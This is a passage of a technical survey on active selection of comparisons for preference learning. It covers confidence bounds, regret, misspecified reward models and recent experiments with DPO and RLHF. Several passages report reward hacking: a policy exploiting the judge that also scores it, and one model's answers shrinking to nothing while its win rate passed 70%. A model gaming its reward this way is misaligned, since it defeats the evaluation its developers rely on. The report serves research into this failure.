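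Deb and colleagues prove the ellipsoid for duels with tools that work for martingales. Hoeffding's lemma limits the effect of one answer: for any fixed vector u, the average of exp(u·z (y − σ(z·θ*))) given the past is at most exp((u·z)²/8). So the quantity

M = exp(u·g − uᵀVu/8)

starts at 1 and never grows on average, whatever rule picks the queries. By a maximal inequality, the probability that M ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Averaging M over a Gaussian distribution of vectors u extends the argument to all directions. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every point in the run,

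gᵀ(V + λI)⁻¹g ≤ ½ ln(1/δ) + ¼ ln( det(V + λI)/λ^d ).

The last term grows like d ln n. For a fixed list of queries, a term of order d replaces it, which is why Zhu and colleagues get slightly better logarithmic factors than the dueling bandit papers. With d = 10, n = 10,000, δ = 0.05, λ = 1 and difference vectors no longer than 1, the square root of the bound is 4.3, compared with 2.6 from a standard bound for a fixed list. The adaptive error bars are about 1.7 times as wide, and making up for that takes 2.8 times as many labels. However, the adaptive bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the learner can stop at any point.

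*Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback* (2026) uses a confidence set with a different shape but a similar penalty. The set contains every θ whose total log loss is within about ln(1/δ) + d ln n of the minimum, and its guarantee also applies to duels and holds at all times.

Adaptivity costs much more when the learner cares about a single direction, such as the value of a warning. For a fixed design, Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, prove that the error in one chosen gap is at most

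3.5 × √( ln(2(2 + m)/δ) ) × width,

where m is the number of distinct difference vectors and the width uses the slope-weighted matrix H. The bound has no factor of d, although it requires enough data to make every queried pair's own width small. The corresponding adaptive bound contains √(d + ln(n/δ)). With 4,096 features and 10,000 labels, that makes the error bar about 18 times as wide, ignoring constants.

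Staged algorithms sort comparisons into bins, which is meant to make the narrower error bar valid for adaptive data, but the sorting is easy to get wrong. Jun and colleagues report a flaw that invalidates the regret bound of SupCB-GLM, an earlier staged algorithm for logistic bandits, and repair it with a new sorting scheme. Saha and Gopalan's Stagewise-Adaptive-Duel algorithm, as printed, also has a flaw, because every bin starts with the same warm-up comparisons. The answers to these comparisons influence which options survive stage 1 and therefore which pairs enter bin 2, so the choice of pairs for bin 2 depends on answers already in that bin. Giving each bin its own warm-up comparisons would remove this dependence.

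A better analysis cannot remove the extra factor for arbitrary adaptive rules. Lin, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Limits of Adaptive Linear Models*, study linear regression with numerical responses. They divide the squared error in one weight by the variance that least squares would have if the same feature vectors had been fixed in advance. This ratio is 1 for a fixed design, but at least of order d ln n for the worst adaptive rule, whatever the estimator.

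*Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (2021) constructs such a rule. In each round, the rule varies one of the first d − 1 features by a preset amount, then sets the last feature to cancel the response expected from that change, assuming that the last weight is 1. If that assumption is right, the responses average close to zero, as they would if every weight were zero, and no estimator can reliably tell the two cases apart.

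No sensible learner would collect data this way, so the lower bound is a worst case. Lin and colleagues also show that the ratio depends on how much of the query is adaptive. If a rule chooses only k of the features and the rest vary independently of its choices, the ratio for an adaptively chosen feature is about k ln n. If a learner adapts ten of 4,096 features in this way, the ratio for each of the ten is about 10 ln n.

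The gap can be larger still for rewards that no finite list of features can represent. Kernel methods handle such rewards by specifying how similar any two inputs are, and the information gain, γ, replaces d ln n in the error bars. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, November 2026) proves that adaptive data need the resulting factor of √γ for some kernels. In the paper's construction, this factor can grow like n^(1/4), while error bars for fixed designs need only logarithmic factors under suitable conditions. The result applies to numerical observations, and it remains open whether the factor is needed for the widely used Matérn and squared exponential kernels.

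### Uncertainty at queries nobody asked

The elliptical potential lemma, which the regret proofs used to add up widths, holds for any sequence of difference vectors. But it bounds the widths only at the queries the learner asked. The lemma would still hold if a learner repeated the same query forever without reducing any other width.

A learner that always asks about the most uncertain pair gets a bound for the whole pool. Let W be the largest width in the pool after T rounds. Extra queries never increase a width, so in every earlier round the largest width, which belonged to the pair the learner chose, was at least W. The T squared widths in the lemma's sum are therefore all at least W², and

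T·W² ≤ Σ w² ≤ 1.44 d ln(1 + T/d),

for λ = 1 and difference vectors no longer than 1. With d = 10 and T = 10,000, every pair in the pool has a width of at most 0.10. An optimal design computed in advance would guarantee 0.03. The argument needs every pair to have been available in every round, so it doesn't apply to a dueling learner that has to wait for a user to bring up a prompt.

Independent queries give a bound on the average width instead. We draw T + 1 queries and let V include all of them, again with λ = 1. The sum of zᵀV⁻¹z over these queries equals the trace of V⁻¹(V − I), so it is at most d. The queries are interchangeable, so the last one contributes at most d/(T + 1) on average. Removing that query from V at most doubles its term, so a fresh query has an average squared width of at most 2d/(T + 1) after T labels.

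This average is a poor measure of uncertainty about rare queries. Suppose that 99% of queries test one useful step, with z = (1, 0), and 1% test a warning, with z = (0, 1). A hundred independent queries often miss the rare kind. When they do, the squared width is 0.0099 for a step and 1 for a warning, the same as with no data, but the average over new queries is only 0.0198. Asking about the most uncertain pair gives 50 labels to each kind and a squared width of 0.0196 for both. Active selection therefore leaves the average almost unchanged here, but reduces precision on common queries and increases it on rare ones. Das and colleagues' odd prompt is an extreme version of the same case.

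In a useful middle case, prompts arrive independently and the learner always picks the most uncertain pair of answers to the current prompt. Because each prompt is a fair sample, the sum in the potential lemma bounds the largest width per prompt, averaged over prompts. This protects against errors on rare answers to common prompts, but not on rare prompts.

### From low regret to a good final policy

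A regret bound describes the answers shown during learning, but a simple conversion turns it into a guarantee for one final policy. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) points out that in ordinary bandits, the learner can recommend each option with probability equal to the fraction of rounds in which it was chosen. The expected loss of the recommendation then equals the expected regret divided by the number of rounds.

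With prompts, the learner instead picks one of the T rounds at random and uses that round's policy from then on. In a duel it also picks one of the two options at random. The prompt in round t is independent of the earlier rounds that shaped the policy, so the expected average regret in that round equals the policy's suboptimality averaged over prompts. Averaging over rounds gives

expected suboptimality = expected R_T / T,

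where R_T is the cumulative regret. Regret of order d√T becomes suboptimality of order d/√T, which is 0.1 for d = 10 and T = 10,000 before κ and the other constants. The conversion also works for J, the reward with a KL penalty. J is concave in the answer probabilities, so the learner can average the policies into one without losing anything, and logarithmic regret becomes a shortfall of order ln T/T.

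Weak regret doesn't convert in this way because it guarantees only that one of the two answers is good, without identifying which one the final policy should give.

The regret bound may hold for prompts in any order, but the conversion needs them to be independent. Suppose household prompts fill the first half of the run and prompts about mixing cleaning products fill the second half. A learner that adapts quickly after the switch has almost no regret per round. But a randomly chosen policy has a probability of one half of coming from the first half, and a policy from that half gives the dangerous answer to mixing prompts, which loses 2. If users later send both kinds of prompt equally often, the expected suboptimality is 0.5.

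A guarantee on the final policy does not imply low regret, because it does not cover what users saw during learning. Consider a learner that asks the most informative queries for n rounds, with regret of 1 in each, and then commits to a policy with suboptimality 1/√n. Over T rounds its regret is about n + T/√n. This is smallest when n = (T/2)^(2/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, the learner explores for 6,300 rounds and its total regret is about 19,000, compared with 1,000 for a learner whose regret is √T.

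Very low regret can harm the final choice. Bubeck and colleagues study problems with three or more options and yes-or-no rewards. If a method guarantees regret of order ln n over n trials on every such problem, its final loss can't shrink faster than some power of 1/n for at least one ordering of the options. Such a method tries poor options only about ln n times, so a misleading run of results for the options it has tried least remains fairly likely. Methods that give every option a number of trials proportional to n can make the final loss exponentially small. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey, describes one such method, Successive Rejects. This comparison applies when n is large, and Bubeck and colleagues find that low-regret methods can still give better recommendations when n is small or moderate.

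### Moving to a new distribution of queries

Suppose the fitted model has a mean squared gap error of ε on the training distribution, and that no query is more than C times as likely under a new distribution as under the training distribution. The error on each query then counts at most C times as much in the average, so the mean squared gap error on the new distribution is at most Cε.

Suppose prompts about mixing chemicals make up 1% of the training queries, and a company builds a product that handles nothing else. Then C is 100. A mean squared error of 0.01 on the training queries, or a typical gap error of 0.1, guarantees only a mean squared error of 1 on the product's queries, or a typical gap error of 1. Since the squared error shrinks like 1/n, restoring the original guarantee takes 100 times as many labels if they come from the old distribution, and far fewer if they come from the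 product's own queries.

The bound is tight only if all of the error falls on the rare queries. It can also be far too loose when the new queries never appeared in training, because C is then infinite. A linear model can often still handle such queries, since only the difference vectors z matter. If Σ is the average of z zᵀ over the training distribution, the error grows by at most a factor equal to the average of zᵀΣ⁻¹z over the new distribution. With 99% of training queries at (1, 0) and 1% at (0, 1), this factor is 100 for (0, 1) and about 101 for (−1, 1), which never appears in training.

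With adaptive queries, there may be no single training distribution to compare with the new one, but the design matrix can take its place. If the ellipsoid guarantees an error of at most β in the V norm, the mean squared gap error on any new distribution is at most β² times the average squared width of its queries. The learner can estimate that average from unlabelled queries before anyone uses the policy on them. This bound holds however the learner chose its queries, as long as the reward is linear in the features.

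### When the reward model is wrong

If the reward model is correct, θ* minimises the expected log loss on each query separately, so it also minimises the average over any mix of queries. The mix therefore affects how fast the MLE converges but not its limit. If no θ fits every query, the MLE converges to the θ with the lowest average loss, which depends on which queries raters answered.

Suppose the model's only feature is the number of steps in an answer. On 90% of prompts, one answer has one more step than the other and is better by 1. On the remaining 10%, one answer has three more steps, all of them padding, and is worse by 1. The difference vectors, longer answer minus shorter, are 1 and 3. One weight can't fit both kinds of prompt, because a positive weight favours padding and a negative weight favours leaving out useful steps.

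With one feature, the width of a pair is proportional to its difference in steps, so a learner that always picks the pair with the largest width selects only padding queries. The table shows what each method converges to as the number of labels grows without limit. In the last two rows, the learner gets labels for every padding query and a random tenth of the others.

| Labelled queries | Fitted weight per step | Prompts with the worse answer |
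|---|---|---|
| Natural mix | 0.32 | 10% |
| Largest width only | −0.33 | 90% |
| All padding queries and a tenth of the others, unweighted | −0.20 | 90% |
| The same labels with importance weights | 0.32 | 10% |

The active learner gets the wrong sign for nine prompts in ten, and more labels increase its confidence without correcting the error. This does not contradict Zhao and Jun's guarantee or those of the dueling bandit algorithms, which all assume a correct reward model.

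The weights in the last row follow *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008). For each query that arrives, the learner chooses a probability p, asks for the label with that probability, and gives a labelled query weight 1/p in the loss. A query with loss ℓ contributes ℓ/p with probability p and zero otherwise, so its expected contribution is ℓ, the same as if every query were labelled. In the example, each labelled query of the common kind counts as ten.

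Large weights increase the variance. Out of 10,000 arriving queries, the learner in the example labels about 1,900. Around 900 of these have weight 10, and by a standard rule of thumb the weighted sample is only as informative as about 1,100 equally weighted labels. Drawing 1,900 labels at random would give the same limit with less noise. If p never falls below p_min, Beygelzimer and colleagues' general worst-case error bound grows in proportion to 1/p_min. The number of labels needed is then at most 2/p_min² times the number for ordinary supervised learning, or 200 times as many when p_min = 0.1.

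Their main algorithm avoids this by basing p on disagreement between models. It keeps every model whose weighted loss so far is close to the lowest, and sets p to the largest difference in loss between any two of them on the new query. The weight 1/p is then large only where the remaining models have nearly the same loss, so it has little effect on their ranking. For N models and losses between 0 and 1, the excess loss after T arriving queries is at most of order √(ln(NT/δ)/T), which doesn't depend on p_min.

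Under further conditions, the method needs roughly L*T + √(T ln N) labels, where L* is the loss of the best model. The paper shows that the first term is unavoidable in general. That term is large for human preferences. If every reward gap is 1, even the true reward mispredicts 27% of choices, so the method can reduce the number of labels by only a constant factor.

Importance weighting also requires every query to have some chance of being selected. A rule that always picks the most uncertain pair gives the other pairs no chance, and weighting cannot make up for their missing labels. Adding a small share of random queries fixes this but makes a few of the weights very large. If the reward model is correct, though, the weights only add noise, and the unweighted MLE is better.

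The weights also recover the best fit for the mix of arriving pairs. If those pairs come from an old model, that fit may not be the best one for a new policy's answers.

### Raters who depart from the model

The theory so far also assumes that every label follows the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption for a learner that compares its own output with a reference policy's in each of K rounds. Each of M sources, such as raters or other reward models, labels every comparison. A source's deviation from the ideal win probability can vary between rounds, but its deviations must add up to at most ω. Regret is the shortfall in the probability of beating the reference.

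When the environment's dynamics are known, the best possible regret is √(K/M) + ω, up to logarithms and factors for the number of features. With K = 10,000, M = 4 and ω = 50, each term is 50. Adding sources increases M, which reduces only the first term. The second term is unavoidable. Suppose one option beats the reference with probability ½ + ω/K and another does so with probability ½. Every source can label by tossing a coin without exceeding its budget, and the labels then contain no information about which option is better. The learner therefore loses ω/2 on average, however many sources it consults.

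A learner that pools all the labels and treats them as unbiased can have regret of order ω√K, or 5,000 in this case. Its error bars account for random noise but not for bias, so they can exclude the true reward, and the learner may then keep choosing a bad option for many rounds. Shi and colleagues' algorithm gives less weight to a comparison when plausible reward functions differ widely on it, because a biased label does the most damage there. Active rules favor these comparisons, so they need protection against biased labels more than random sampling does.

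A budget of 50 over 10,000 rounds allows an average departure of half a percentage point. Raters who consistently favor long answers might depart by five percentage points in every round. Then ω is 0.05K, and the bound on regret per round never falls below about 0.05. The theorem therefore covers occasional or fading errors, but not a persistent bias, which changes what the learner learns.

If the learner must also learn how its actions affect an environment, as a robot does, the bound gains another term of order √K. Adding raters doesn't reduce this term, because the learner observes the environment only once per run, however many raters judge that run.

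Confidence ellipsoids can also remain valid under a limited amount of corruption. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) proves this for an ellipsoid built from adaptive data. The ellipsoid's radius grows by an amount proportional to the total corruption, with no additional factor of κ.

### Training a different model on the same comparisons

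Comparisons that one model selected may later be used to train another. Van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, call a selected sample reusable if the second model does better with it, on average, than with a random sample of queries. They argue that no selection rule can achieve this for every second model. Any active rule takes fewer samples from some region than random sampling would, and a model that depends on that region does better with random data.

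Importance weights can correct the bias that active selection introduces into an average, but they can't add information about regions where few points were selected. In one of van Tulder and Loog's experiments, a linear classifier selected points from two dense clusters inside a ring of outliers, and a quadratic classifier then trained on the weighted selection. The quadratic classifier consistently did worse than when it trained on random points, often because a single outlier with a huge weight distorted the fit. The experiment needed careful tuning to produce this failure. In tests on public datasets, training one classifier on points selected by another worked for some pairs of classifiers and not for others.

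These experiments were on classification, but the linear theory gives a way to check a set of comparisons before reusing it for a new model. The martingale argument doesn't depend on the selection rule, so the confidence ellipsoid also holds for the new model, provided its reward model is correct and its features don't come from the same labels. The confidence widths change because the new features give each query a new difference vector. The team can recompute V from the old queries without asking any rater.

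Suppose the selecting model's only feature is the number of steps, and its rule picks 10,000 pairs that differ greatly in that number but never in whether they include a warning. For a new model with a warning feature, the width in the direction of that feature is the same as with no data. If 1% of the available pairs differ in whether they include a warning, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 such pairs.

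## Experiments comparing active, random and offline queries

A method that selects its own queries usually differs from offline training in two ways. Raters see answers from the current model instead of the initial one, and a program chooses which pairs they compare. To separate these effects, an experiment needs three versions with equal numbers of labels:

- **Offline:** the initial model writes all the answers.
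- **Fresh random:** the current model writes the answers, and the program pairs them at random.
- **Fresh selected:** the current model writes the answers, and a rule picks the pairs.

The difference in performance between offline and fresh random queries measures the value of fresh answers, while only the difference between fresh random and fresh selected queries measures the value of selection. Many published label savings are calculated by comparing fresh selected queries with offline ones, so they include both effects.

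### Early results

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared their standard active method with random selection and with an offline version that collected all its queries at the start of training. The active method used the disagreement rule described earlier, with three reward networks, and kept one of every ten candidate pairs. The tests used 700 simulated labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Active selection gave mixed results, but collecting no new queries during training was clearly harmful. In Pong, an agent trained only on early queries sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on indefinitely.

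Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, tested selection from a fixed pool of 92,858 already labelled pairs of Reddit post summaries. Their method, BAL-PM, scores a pair by its information gain under an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model, and adds a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen. To predict people's choices equally well, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on new Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles, which the pool did not contain.

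Information gain without the bonus was no better than random selection on the Reddit data. It chose pairs in batches, without updating the model between picks, so it often picked several pairs that would give the model the same information. Only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. Random selection also wasted labels on repeated prompts, because the pool had only about 14,000 distinct ones. Part of BAL-PM's reduction in labels therefore comes from avoiding repeated prompts, which requires no model of the raters. In an ablation, the information gain also contributed.

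The saving on Reddit summaries was about the same with base models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters. But all these results measure how well a reward model predicts choices, and Melo and colleagues did not train a policy on it. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) analyzes how selection affects a policy when the learner obtains numerical rewards for an existing dataset. Because the dataset is fixed, selection can reduce only the part of the loss bound that comes from uncertainty about rewards. It helps most when it reduces uncertainty in directions that good policies are likely to use.

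### Google DeepMind's tenfold saving

In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues ran all three versions with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts, collecting one label per prompt. Their full method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to reach the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The win rate is the average probability that the rater prefers the trained model's answer to the initial model's, over 1,000 held-out prompts.

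For each prompt, the current model writes 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs. An ensemble of 100 small networks, all attached to one reward model, predicts the win probability for every pair. The program sends the rater the pair whose predictions vary most across the ensemble. In one example, where the task was to classify a comment about water-rich foods as positive or negative, the variance was lowest for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and highest for "positive" and "Neutral."

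This method's tenfold saving is relative to offline training, so it also includes the effect of differences that have nothing to do with queries. The online versions add a small positive constant, the "affirmative nudge", to every reinforcement signal, because without it their performance collapses partway through training. They also update the policy on the answers that the reward model ranks highest and lowest among the sixteen, and on an extra batch of unlabelled prompts. The offline version updates the policy on random pairs and has no nudge. So even the gain from online updating may come partly from better optimisation.

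The version that labels two of the sixteen answers at random is the right control for selection because it shares these changes. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and selection each bring very large gains, but they report win rates only as curves and do not report how many labels selection alone saves. The full method also differs from this control in two small ways. The selected pair enters the policy update as well as the reward model's training data, and a small neural network replaces the reward model's linear last layer, though that network did not improve the other versions.

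(A fourth version retrains from the initial model after every 25,600 labels, using the latest policy to write the next answers. At 20,000 labels it has not yet received any fresh answers, so at the headline budget it is no different from offline training.)

The simulated Bradley-Terry rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The same reward model computed the final win rates, so a policy that exploited the model's mistakes would still score well.

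The paper also projects a thousandfold saving, with a million labels matching a billion offline ones. This is an extrapolation from the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted separately for each method. For the saving to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the full method as for offline training. With one label for each of 200,000 prompts, the offline curve has to stretch 5,000 times beyond the data.

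Label savings of this kind also look large whenever the slower method's win rate barely rises with more labels. If b is 0.1, for example, ten times as many labels raise a win rate of 70% only to 76%, so a lead of six percentage points is equivalent to a tenfold saving.

### A rule that did not beat random pairs

A month later, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent benefit from active selection. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters using online DPO, choosing pairs either actively or at random. Both methods used fresh answers and the same number of labels, so the comparison isolates the effect of selection. The labels came from judges ranging from a weak reward model to GPT-5. Random pairs had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, and actively selected pairs did in the other 10.

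Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on random pairs raised its win rate against the initial model to 54.7%, as judged by GPT-5, while training on selected pairs left it at 49.0%. One cycle of choosing queries and updating the model also took 181 seconds with selection, compared with 9 seconds without it. The extra time might be worthwhile if people supplied the labels and selection reduced the number needed, but here it did not reduce that number.

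The win rates can mislead, because the judge that supplied the labels also scored the results. In one run, Gemma-2B's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters to nothing by step 500, while its win rate rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured the change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

The only apparent advantage of selecting pairs appeared on these benchmarks. On harmlessness prompts with Beaver, a safety-trained judge, Gemma-2B lost 9.6 percentage points with random pairs and nothing with selected ones. With the weak DeBERTa judge, it lost 12.4 points with random pairs and 0.4 with selected ones. The 9.6-point loss is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 15.9, which is consistent with one run losing about 28 points and the other two remaining stable.

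Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may stabilise fragile models, but their results on general instructions are less favourable. With the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points with both random and selected pairs, and with DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B collapsed with selected pairs but not with random ones. Over all 27 combinations, the average loss exceeded 9 points six times with random pairs and three times with selected ones. This is only weak evidence that selection prevents collapse, because each average may reflect a single bad run out of three.

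The study tests one rule, which first picks the prompts on which the model's answers are least predictable and then the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implied reward. This rule is nearly the opposite of near-tie selection and does not account for which directions earlier queries have tested, so the null result does not carry over to near-tie rules or to optimal designs. The rule's name is also ambiguous. *CoAct* (2026) uses "preference certainty" for a baseline that picks the pairs with the least certain outcome, and attributes it to the same earlier paper, by Muldrew and colleagues.

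Selecting pairs with large implied gaps is a poor choice for DPO in particular. The size of the update from a labelled pair is proportional to σ(−m), where m is the winner's implied lead before the update. This factor is 0.5 when the implied gap is zero. When the gap is 3, the factor is 0.95 if the rater disagrees with the policy's ranking, but only 0.05 if the rater agrees, so the pair barely changes the policy. Selecting these pairs is therefore useful only while raters often disagree with the policy's ranking of them.

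### Selection by gradients and by votes

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026) observed this decline in *ActiveDPO*, where they tested a similar large-gap rule. On Llama-2, the rule did well in the first round but later fell behind random selection. They explain that the pairs with large gaps include many confident mistakes at first, but later are mostly pairs the model already ranks correctly.

ActiveDPO selects pairs by uncertainty width. An answer's features are the gradient of DPO's implied reward with respect to a small set of trainable weights, so a pair's difference vector is the difference between its two answers' gradients. ActiveDPO compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers and scales it to norm 1, because the norm varies with the length of the answer. It then repeatedly picks the pair with the largest width, given all the pairs chosen so far.

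Lin and colleagues compared ActiveDPO with random selection on summarisation and long-form question answering, using Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B. In each round, the current model wrote three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and ActiveDPO picked 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. A reward model labelled those pairs and later scored the trained policy's answers to 100 prompts. Lin and colleagues report that ActiveDPO gave higher average rewards than random selection in all six combinations of model and task, although its lead had nearly disappeared by the last round for Llama-2-7B on summarisation. They show the results as curves and give no figures for the size of the gain.

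ActiveDPO and the random baseline both used fresh answers, so the difference between them comes from how they select queries. The comparison with Active Preference Optimization is less informative because that baseline kept the initial model's answers throughout.

The theory behind ActiveDPO covers very wide, fully connected networks, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no proof for language models. There are also too few labels for the confidence widths to give useful error bars, since 1,000 labels would leave at least 7,192 of the 8,192 directions untested. In practice, the selection rule mainly ensures that each new pair differs from the earlier ones.

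In *AERO* (November 2026), Singhal, Huang and Fayek reported further gains, measured against online DPO with random pairs. They trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on up to 30,000 labels from a reward model. For each prompt, the current model generates 20 answers, and each member of an ensemble of reward networks votes for the best one. If the votes are split, AERO requests a label. If they mostly agree, the ensemble labels the pair whose outcome it predicts most confidently, and the policy trains on that label too.

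On both small models, AERO had the highest win rate for most of the run, and an older active method called SEA came second. Adding an exploration bonus to DPO helped much less. SEA's lead over random pairs suggests that choosing which pairs to label helps when the answers are newly generated. AERO's lead is harder to interpret, because its policy also trains on comparisons that the ensemble labelled without extra queries. The 8-billion-parameter model had only a single run.

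AERO also discards pairs for which its ensemble members predict a preference probability near 50%. This filter does not remove the useful near-ties, in which the members make confident but conflicting predictions.

### Pairs with a large quality gap

In all the online experiments above, one model wrote both answers. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open-weight models answer every prompt and used a large language model as the judge. They compared several selection rules on about 60,000 prompts. On each resulting dataset, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and a separate reward model. The table gives improvements over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

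| Rule | Pair it selects | Policy: mean gain on four benchmarks | Reward model: gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain win probability | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | The best answers under two random draws of the reward | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | The best answer under one draw and the worst under another | 0.127 | 0.312 |
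| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | Answers from a large and a small Qwen 3 model, with the large one assumed to win | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By that standard, InfoMax, which follows the logic of pure exploration, produced a reward model no better than random pairs did, and a worse policy. The two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, select pairs with large gaps and did well on both measures. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs beat policies trained on 60,000 random ones. AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA, two of the four benchmarks, account for more than 80% of DRTS's lead over random pairs in the table.

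Double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection on both measures, even though it found good answers, as a method with a regret guarantee should. It then compared these answers with each other. Its guarantee limits the reward lost while collecting the data but does not cover how well another model will learn from the data.

A pair with a large gap can train a policy well because DPO starts with the policy equal to its reference. Every implied gap is then zero, so each label pushes the policy towards the winner with the same weight. If the true gap is u, the better answer wins with probability σ(u), and the average push towards it is proportional to 2σ(u) − 1, which is 0.10 for a gap of 0.2 and 0.99 for a gap of 5. Moving the same amount of probability to the better answer also gains 25 times as much reward at the larger gap. If the pairs are otherwise alike, a label at a gap of 5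 therefore improves the policy's expected reward about 250 times as much in the first step.

For estimating the reward gap, saturation reverses the order, and the label at the smaller gap is worth far more.

The prompt about mixing cleaning products illustrates the difference. If a reward model has already learned how much a warning is worth, another vote for the answer with the warning adds almost no information. But a policy that gives the warning only 1% of the time still has to give it more often, and training on the pair makes it do so.

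DeltaQwen, the extreme case, uses no labels, and its policy had the highest average score in the table. DPO can learn from the contrast between a strong and a weak model even if nobody compares their answers. The same data produced by far the worst reward model. A reward model can fit all these pairs by recognising the larger model's style, without learning to tell two strong answers apart. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor result to a lack of diversity.

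Pairs with a large gap can still be useful to a reward model, since DeltaUCB produced the best reward model in the table. DeltaUCB's pairs came from 30 models, so they differed in many ways. Large differences in features can also make up for a flatter σ, up to a point.

A learner with a separate reward model can choose queries that inform that model and still train the policy on other data. Asghari and colleagues ask the rater to label the most uncertain pair, but they update the policy mostly on answers that the reward model already ranks far apart. Similarly, AERO requests labels for the prompts on which its ensemble disagrees and labels the rest itself.

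The large advantage over random pairs also depends on the training method. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random pairs did much better than they had with DPO, but only with large datasets. DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best rules and needed far fewer pairs.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Candidate answers | Labels | Rater | Selected pairs compared with random ones |
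|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | Fixed pool | Up to about 24,000 | People | 33–68% fewer labels |
| Asghari and colleagues | 16 per prompt, current model | Up to 200,000 | Simulated, Bradley-Terry | Better, no separate figure |
| Oh and colleagues | Current model | 10,000 prompts per task | Reward models and GPT-5 | No consistent gain |
| Lin and colleagues | 3 per prompt, current model | 50 per round | Reward model | Better, no separate figure |
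| Singhal and colleagues | 20 per prompt, current model | Up to 30,000 | Reward model | Better, partly from free labels |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 other models | Up to 60,000 | Language model | From worse to much better, depending on the rule |

Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs do well because a strong model's fresh answers are already informative. This may be partly right, but Asghari and colleagues also used fresh answers, from a larger model, and still found a benefit from active selection. They used more prompts, and more varied ones, covering coding, mathematics, summarisation and creative writing. The evidence on model size is mixed. Lin and colleagues say that the results of different selection rules tend to be more similar on larger models, but the saving from BAL-PM hardly changed in models of up to 140 billion parameters.

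A rule that selects pairs with large quality gaps also depends on the candidate pool. Thirty models of very different ability provide a large gap on almost every prompt, while several samples from one model are usually much closer in quality, which leaves fewer large gaps to select. The results also depend on which model measures the gap. DRTS and DeltaUCB use a separate reward model, and DPO starts only after the dataset is complete, so a pair with a large gap still has its full effect on the policy. Oh and colleagues measured the gap with the policy in training, which tends to select preferences that the policy has already learned.

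With a fixed pool, the advantage of active selection must disappear as the number of labels grows, because random selection eventually labels every pair. By the end of the Reddit experiment, BAL-PM had used about a quarter of its pool. Lin and colleagues labelled only one candidate pair in 60, and Asghari and colleagues one in 120. When the current model keeps generating new answers, the pool never runs out, and the advantage can persist or grow.

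Lin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the selection rule matters. They tested a large-gap rule and a width rule in the same pipeline, and the width rule did better. The variance rule of Asghari and colleagues differs even more from a large-gap rule. Suppose an ensemble's estimates of the reward gap range from 4 to 8 for one pair and from −1 to 1 for another. A large-gap rule picks the first pair. The variance rule picks the second, because its predicted win probability ranges from 27% to 73%, while the first pair's ranges only from 98.2% to 99.97%.

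None of the 2026 experiments in the table collected new labels from people. Melo and colleagues note that human raters typically agree with each other on 60% to 75% of pairs. If all pairs had the same reward gap under a Bradley-Terry model, that agreement would imply a gap between 1.0 and 1.8, where σ is still fairly steep. A rule that helps mainly by avoiding saturated pairs would then offer little benefit. Lin and colleagues point out that noisy labels can also hide differences between rules.

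The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. DeltaQwen's data gave the best average policy score but the worst reward model. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, random pairs gave all three models a higher win rate on harmlessness prompts, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, but selected pairs gave them better benchmark accuracy.
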